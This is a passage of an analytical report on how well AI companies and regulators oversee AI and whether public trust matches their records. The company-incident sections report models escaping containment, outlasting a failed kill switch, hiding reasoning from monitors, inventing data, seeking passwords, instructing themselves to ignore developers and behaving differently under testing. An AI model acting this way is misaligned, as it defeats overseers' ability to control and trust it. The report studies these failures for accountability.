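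Even so, the limit Anthropic defended in the negotiation was narrower than its earlier policy, which had banned military applications. And when journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about its possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Anthropic apparently can't always tell whether its customers respect its limits.

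### OpenAI's pauses and deadlines

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their controls and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also said it was tightening the isolation of its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

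The isolation failed again a month later, on September 20, when a research model in a restricted environment found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reported that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said it would resume after validating its fixes and testing them further.

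OpenAI met a disclosure deadline that it had set four days before the escape. It had promised to publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The escape happened on a Sunday, and OpenAI had published a report by about the following Friday, five business days later.

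OpenAI kept this promise, but it was easy to keep because OpenAI decides when an incident is ready. Complex cases that involve other organizations have no fixed deadline. In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and the authorities did not hear about it until September. This happened before the promise, but the new rules could allow a similar delay.

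It is hard to say how much OpenAI gave up by pausing. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed out that the company's talk of slowing down coincided with a shortage of computing power, which had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training can free up chips for paying customers. However, OpenAI also decided to start a new training run instead of resuming the one for the model that escaped in September. That wastes work whether or not chips are scarce, so OpenAI probably did give something up in the September pause.

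On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, which are detailed arguments that a system is safe, as an aspiration. By November 18, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was training its frontier models without live internet access and could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

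The 35-second figure is easier to check than most safety promises. An outside inspector could order a halt without warning and time it. The inspector could also ask for each training run's safety documentation and check whether it is dated before the run. Until somebody does this, the public has only OpenAI's word that it has fixed what failed in September.

### Unreleased models

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models, which the public has never seen, could be safely released. These models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had reportedly hidden their reasoning or given human monitors a false account of it. Employees disagreed about whether the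 problem could be fixed, and some feared executives would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Outsiders can't check either side's claims. "Many employees" could mean fifty people or a thousand, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But employees also know more than outsiders and risk their jobs by talking. Even if their account is right, it is ambiguous evidence about how well the company oversees its models. A company that refuses to release a dangerous model is doing part of its job as an overseer, but it is failing at another part if it can't control the model in its own laboratory.

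An independent body could survey all safety staff anonymously every year and publish the response rate. Boeing's 2016 survey of its employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf would have been a useful warning if the public had seen it at the time.

### Do people trust the better companies more?

Most polls cover AI companies as a group, but a few rate them separately. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) includes surveys from March and April 2026 in which the polling company Morning Consult asked Americans whether they trust each brand to do the right thing. The table shows those results beside the Safety Index scores.

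| Brand in the poll | Safety Index score | Trust minus distrust | No opinion | Trust among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | +8 | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | +9 | 44% | 58% |
| Gemini (Google) | 2.01 | +23 | 47% | 72% |
| Meta AI | 1.32 | +8 | 32% | 56% |
| xAI | 0.65 | −2 | 80% | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0 | 68% | 50% |

The companies with the worst Safety Index scores are also the least trusted. The correlation between score and trust minus distrust is 0.64, but with only six companies the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.35 to 0.96. Among people with an opinion, the correlation is 0.81, with an interval from about 0 to 0.98. This is weak evidence that the public can tell safer companies from less safe ones, and people could have ranked the companies this way without knowing anything about safety. They may distrust DeepSeek because it is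 Chinese and xAI because of Elon Musk.

Ratings also depend on the brand name used. ChatGPT's rating in the United States is +18, twice that of its maker, OpenAI. Gemini's lead over OpenAI and Anthropic may partly come from comparing a familiar product with two companies.

Other polls put the companies in different orders. Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in the 2026 Axios Harris reputation ranking, the same order as in the Safety Index. Only people who said they were familiar with a company could rate it, and each company got about 325 ratings, according to The Harris Poll. But The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reported that more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, compared with roughly 70% for Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Some of them may have been reacting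 to an unfamiliar name, since Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT and only 51% had heard of Anthropic's Claude.

Most people probably don't rank AI companies by trustworthiness. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), most respondents had little to say about particular AI companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. The minority who know the companies may rank them in roughly the right order.

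Calibration can't be tested with these data because a grade of C+ and a trust rating of +8 are not on a common scale. Testing responsiveness would require polls about each company's safety work, taken before and after events such as the September escape. The polls that rate companies separately asked about their reputation or whether they do the right thing, and nearly all were taken before the summer's incidents.

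### Why trust is low

Some of the low trust clearly extends beyond AI companies. Laughlin reported that Americans rated AI companies at −14 for using AI responsibly, slightly better than large technology companies (−18), news organizations (−22) and the federal government (−28). They gave positive ratings only to themselves, their families and their friends. But dislike of technology firms can't be the whole explanation, because people don't dislike them all. Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had the best reputation of any company in that year's ranking, while Meta and X did poorly.

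Trust in the same company also varies widely between countries. ChatGPT's rating is +80 in Nigeria, +72 in India and +3 in Canada. OpenAI's record of testing its models and keeping its promises is the same for everyone, so it can't explain the 77-point gap between Nigeria and Canada. Nigerians may get more out of the product or have heard less about its failures.

Americans often distrust AI companies for reasons other than oversight. When Morning Consult listed criticisms of AI companies, 39% of adults agreed that people had used the products to spread misinformation, and 38% that the products threaten jobs, which could be true even of a company that tested every model perfectly. But 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns, and only 13% that they are upfront about limitations and risks. Those answers relate more closely to the companies' conduct, and the Safety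 Index supports them. It found that several companies' leaders make reassuring statements that don't match how the companies behave.

Polls over time give little sign that people are following events. Pew found equally low confidence in AI companies in 2024 and early 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September 2026, despite the Hugging Face break-in and the disclosures that followed. That question is about AI rather than the companies that make it, so it could miss a loss of trust in them.

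Low trust in AI companies therefore seems to match their record more than it is based on it. People have good grounds to doubt that the companies will stop when their own rules require it, since four of the leading companies have weakened those rules. Doubting that they publish anything useful is too cynical about the top three but about right for xAI. Most people would probably give pollsters the same answer even if the companies had kept every pledge, because few know what the pledges were.

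### When disclosure looks like failure

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had concealed mistakes, invented data, searched for other people's passwords and written themselves instructions to ignore their developers. A company that had published nothing would have looked better that week. But xAI scored 14 out of 100 on transparency partly because it disclosed nothing about the risks of its models, and that lack of disclosure is not evidence that its models behave well.

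Suppose company A has 10 serious incidents in a year, notices 8 and discloses all 8. Company B has 30, notices 10 and discloses 2. Newspapers will report four times as many incidents at A as at B, though B had three times as many and failed to notice most of them. The indices partly correct for this by giving points for disclosure. But most people read the headlines and not the indices, so disclosing incidents can raise a company's score and lower its public standing.

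Public trust affects what companies disclose. Suppose a company loses 1 unit of reputation if it discloses an incident, and 5 units if it hides the incident and somebody finds out. Hiding it then loses less reputation on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing incidents voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards for doing so. If the public punishes OpenAI for disclosing incidents, other companies will learn not to disclose theirs.

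A fairer measure would be the share of a company's incidents that it discloses before anyone else does. Researchers can estimate that share if outsiders also look for incidents. Suppose a company discloses 20 incidents, and outside investigators independently find 10, of which 4 were already on the company's list. This suggests that the company disclosed about 40% of its incidents, which implies about 50 in total. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The estimate also assumes that outsiders are as likely to find an undisclosed incident as a disclosed one, which may be false if companies disclose mainly what they expect others to discover.

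Such outside searches have begun. The research group Transluce reported in September that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when TechSpot covered the report, and the department found no evidence that its website or databases were affected. One disputed case is too little for an estimate, but a few dozen would show which companies disclose their failures before outsiders find them.

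## AI regulators and certifiers: public trust compared with enforcement

Outside bodies oversee some AI products, but few of these bodies have existed long enough to have a record. The two best documented are the New York City department that enforces a law on hiring software and the FDA, which authorizes medical devices that use AI.

### New York's law on hiring software

Many employers use software to score or filter job applicants. New York City's Local Law 144 requires them to have an independent auditor check such software for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results, and to tell applicants about the software. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

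The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's *impact ratio* is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the law took effect, one news outlet described it as making companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist." An applicant who believed this was trusting the city to enforce a limit on bias that the law does not set.

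Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore use the same program and have different duties. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 95% of employers without an audit report may not be breaking the law, because they may not use such software or may have decided that theirs falls outside the law. Outsiders can therefore count only the employers that comply, a situation the study calls "null compliance."

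An employer that isn't sure whether the law applies has a good reason not to publish an audit. The fine for one violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while an audit showing a low ratio could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more.

The published audits are also weak evidence that the software is fair. Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, and there are 20 more applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio would be 0.75 if the software had rejected them all and 1.08 if it had selected them all. Under worst-case assumptions about such applicants, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick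 and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if applicants of unknown race or sex resemble the others.

Some auditors tested software on invented data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which can't reveal anything about the software. Another audit firm marked tools as having "passed" various standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. That may be because employers don't publish failures. But more than half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so auditors were not simply hiding bad results.

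### The Comptroller repeats the city's checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

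This was in effect a back-check of an AI regulator, and such checks are very rare. If the one problem the department found was among the 17, its catch rate was about 6% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1% to 29%). The interval assumes that the problems were independent, though one careless auditor could have caused several. The Comptroller called the problems "potential," so some may not have been violations, but even if only 8 were real, the department would have caught just 1 in 8.

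According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies came from lists that academics and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had made of employers with published audits, so they were not a random sample. The 6% therefore applies only to employers that had published something, and doesn't measure how many violators the department missed among those that had published nothing. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and so may gain from stricter enforcement.

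The department mostly waited for complaints, and its commissioner told the City Council in June 2025 that it had not received a significant number. But when the Comptroller's staff phoned in test complaints through the city's 311 line, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Even if the phone line had worked, a low number of complaints would have been weak evidence that employers were complying, because applicants seldom know why an employer rejected them.

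*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) also states that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to fill the gap. Anyone who read this had good reason to expect little of the department, but few job applicants read council testimony. The department had also made little use of the city technology office's experts, who were available to help, so money was not the only problem.

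After the audit, the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The department also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would see little evidence if it were missing most violations.

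The department has changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, a larger budget, more staff and a new data division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The department's changes make better enforcement more likely, but they don't show how accurate it is. The Comptroller could measure that by repeating the exercise with a new set of companies.

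### AI medical devices

The FDA's list of AI devices included 1,614 authorizations by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. About 96% went through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route doesn't require a new trial on patients.

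Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI-enabled medical devices (6.3%) had been recalled by November 2024. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 43 of 903 (4.8%) by August 2024. The 60 devices in the first study had 182 recalls among them, so there were 19 recalls per 100 devices, although only 6 in 100 devices had one. About 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

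Both studies also examined whether devices with less clinical testing did worse. In Ren and colleagues' data, 7.8% of the 218 devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of the 505 with one. For another 180 devices, it was unclear whether there had been a study, and 7.2% of those were recalled.

The threefold difference shrinks after adjusting for other features of the devices. Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and testing an algorithm on patients would not prevent hardware faults such as a battery failure. Lee and colleagues reported a stronger link, with the odds of a recall 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical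 validation. They adjusted for the device's specialty, age and type of manufacturer, but apparently not for whether it included hardware. Testing probably helps, but these studies can't establish by how much. A device can also be counted as tested when little is known about the test. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study had disclosed how the study was designed.

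The recall rate can understate the FDA's false-pass rate. About 60% of the authorizations date from 2023 or later, so many devices have had little time to fail. A recall also depends on somebody noticing a fault. If a program misses 12% of tumors when its maker promised 8%, a single doctor is unlikely to notice. *From model failure to system harm* reports that the research literature contains no overall rate of harm from medical AI, because nobody knows how many times it has been used. It also cites a finding that 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates, so the version in a hospital may not be the one the FDA reviewed.

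Hospitals could measure false passes more directly. They could run 1,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses through every authorized product of one type, without warning the makers, and compare each product's error rate with the rate reported in its application. The polls on confidence in the FDA don't cover AI devices, so the results can't yet be compared with what the public expects.

### Europe after the delays

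Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. National authorities, with notified bodies for some products, are supposed to handle high-risk systems.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The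 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three weeks is quick for a new regulator, but outsiders can't judge the value of the requests until they learn what the office did with the answers.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The break-in happened in July, before the AI Office could compel answers, so it is a poor basis for blaming the office. But it suggests that a good future measure would be the share of serious incidents the office knows about before the public does. The office now has separate channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, so it should be able to learn of incidents sooner.

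The rules for high-risk systems have no enforcement record because a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Notified bodies have therefore had no chance to pass or fail anything under those rules. By March 2026, only 8 member states had reportedly told the Commission about their contact points, which were due in August 2025. Europeans who tell pollsters today that they trust the EU to control high-risk AI are predicting how it will perform, and that missed deadline is one of the few facts they can base the prediction on.

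### California and the testing institutes

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As enacted, the law requires the emergency services office to start publishing anonymized incident summaries in 2027, so the public can't yet compare what companies reported with what journalists and researchers found.

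The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are closer to laboratories than to regulators. They test models that companies share voluntarily and publish some of the results, but neither can stop a release. In late 2024, the UK institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

| Body | Power over companies | What outsiders can see | What would count as failure |
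|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can inspect, restrict and fine | That it has sent requests for information | Learning of serious incidents from the news |
| California under SB 53 | Can seek penalties in court | Companies' safety frameworks; incident summaries from 2027 | A company hides an incident and the state never finds out |
| UK AI Security Institute | None over release | Some test results and research | A model does something dangerous that the tests had ruled out |
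| CAISI | None over release | Some test results | The same |

If a testing institute finds a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the institute has done its job, though people who expected it to protect them will feel let down. Pollsters should therefore ask whether people trust it to *find* dangers. Researchers could then compare the answers with the institute's false-pass rate, the share of its negative findings that turn out to be wrong. If 50 tests each conclude that a model can't perform some dangerous task, and within six months outsiders show that 5 of those conclusions were wrong, the rate is at least 10%. To calculate it, researchers would need the institute to publish all its negative findings with dates, and it may have security reasons to withhold some.

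### Certificates for AI

The best-known AI certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI. A company normally chooses and pays its certifier. Accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers, partly by reviewing their files and watching them at work, though certifiers are likely to be more careful than usual when they are being watched. There appear to be no public figures on how often certifiers pass companies that should have failed.

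An accurate ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could still mislead, because the standard concerns a company's procedures, and a company can deserve its certificate and still sell a harmful product. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) scored ten AI standards, laws and labels on eight dimensions. It rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance but gave it no credit for real-world impact. None of the ten required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves.

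One proposal is a new kind of certificate based on outcomes. An independent institution would examine AI systems as people use them, keep monitoring them after release, and award tiers according to the strength of the evidence. One argument for it is that even professional buyers can't judge AI systems. In a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, 73% thought responsible companies were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

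Measuring outcomes would address the gap between good paperwork and good products. AI also presents its own problem, because advanced models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior, much as PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel before announced audits. Measuring outcomes would help here too, because monitoring a system in ordinary use is more like an unannounced audit.

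The proposal is less convincing about who would oversee the certifier. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want it to be free of conflicts of interest, but they also want companies to seek certification for commercial advantage, and they don't settle who would pay. They suggest periodic reviews of whether certifiers agree with one another, but certifiers can agree and still be wrong. Two auditors using the same bad checklist would both have given the melon plant a 96. They also admire a green building scheme that lets a strong score in one area offset a weak one in another. That is fine for water and lighting, but some faults should rule out a safety certificate however high the other scores are. Their minimum level of risk control could serve that purpose if it were strict enough.

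Under other proposals, independent auditors with access to confidential records would examine the developers of the most capable models. Only a handful of such developers exist, so even a perfect back-check of every audit would yield too few cases to estimate a false-pass rate. A regulator could get more cases by planting faults. With a company's cooperation, it could alter the safety records of a practice project in 40 ways, such as deleting a failed test or changing the date of an approval, and count how many alterations the auditor finds. If the auditor finds 30, its catch rate is 75%, with a confidence interval of about 59% to 87%. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so this rate would be more useful for comparing auditors than for predicting what share of real faults they will miss.

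### Trust in independent experts

When Navigator Research asked Americans in October 2026 whom they trusted to regulate AI, they most often chose independent experts, who have hardly any record as regulators. That choice may still have been sensible. In New York, university and ACLU researchers found audits based on random numbers while the department was finding almost nothing. People who know that the experts aren't selling a product or running for office have a reason to prefer them, even without a track record.

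The New York case also supports a less flattering interpretation, that respondents were trusting a body of experts nobody has set up. The people who performed the random-number audits were "independent" as Local Law 144 requires, but employers hired them. The researchers who exposed those audits were more independent, but they couldn't demand records, so they couldn't say how many employers were breaking the law. The Comptroller could examine the department's own files but works for the government. Respondents may have been imagining experts with the researchers' motives and the Comptroller's powers.

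Some evidence suggests that merely knowing about an overseer is reassuring. Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* (2022) cites a British report in which 82% of people felt more protected when they had heard of the regulator. The figure would be the same whether they had heard good things about the regulator or found its name alone comforting.

A pollster could separate the two interpretations by giving each half of a sample a different description of the experts. One half would rate "independent experts whom the AI company chooses and pays," and the other half would rate "independent experts whom a public agency assigns and pays." If the first group's ratings are much lower, people care whether the experts are actually independent of the company. If the ratings are about the same, people are probably responding to the word "independent."

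### A measurement plan for New York

Local Law 144 is a good place to try a full comparison of trust and record. It has a defined job, one responsible department, a rough baseline from the Comptroller and a recent change of leadership. The survey would begin by explaining the law in two sentences and then ask:

*Suppose that 100 employers in New York City break the rules on automated hiring tools this year. How many of them do you think the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection will catch?*

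Respondents could answer "don't know." Researchers would also ask whether they had heard of the department, and whether they thought the law banned biased software or only required employers to test and disclose. Without that last question, researchers could mistake a misunderstanding of the law for trust in the department.

To measure the department's enforcement record, an independent team would investigate 200 randomly chosen employers and count how many of the violators the department had already caught by any means. The city would have to give the team legal access to hiring records, because without it the team would face the problem of null compliance, as everyone else does. The department must not know which employers are in the sample.

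| When | Step |
|---|---|
| January | Survey 1,500 New Yorkers |
| January to December | The department enforces the law as usual |
| Following January | The department hands over a dated list of every violator it caught |
| February to June | The team investigates 200 random employers for violations during the previous year |
| July | The team publishes the catch rate, the false accusations and its methods |
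| October | Repeat the survey to see whether people have noticed |

Suppose the team finds 60 violators, of whom the department had caught 24. The department's catch rate is then 40%, with a confidence interval of about 28% to 53%. If the team finds only 20 violators and the catch rate is the same, the interval widens to about 19% to 64%, and the team should investigate more employers before publishing.

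The researchers should decide in advance what would count as misplaced trust. A reasonable rule is to count trust as misplaced if the average expectation is at least 10 points outside the interval. With 24 of 60 caught, an average answer above 63 would mean the public is credulous, and one below 18 would mean it is cynical. An average in between would leave the question open. They should also report the typical size of individual errors.

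Repeating the plan every year would test responsiveness. If the catch rate rose from 40% to 60% while the average expectation rose from 70 to 71, responsiveness would be 0.05, and the public's trust would depend very little on the department's work. With 60 violators a year, a change of less than about 18 points in the catch rate could easily be due to chance, so a gradual improvement would take several years to confirm.

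The Comptroller's figures allow a rough version of the test for employers that had published audits. The department probably caught no more than 29% of the violations in those audits. By the same rule, if New Yorkers in 2025 expected the department to catch more than 39% of them, their trust was misplaced.
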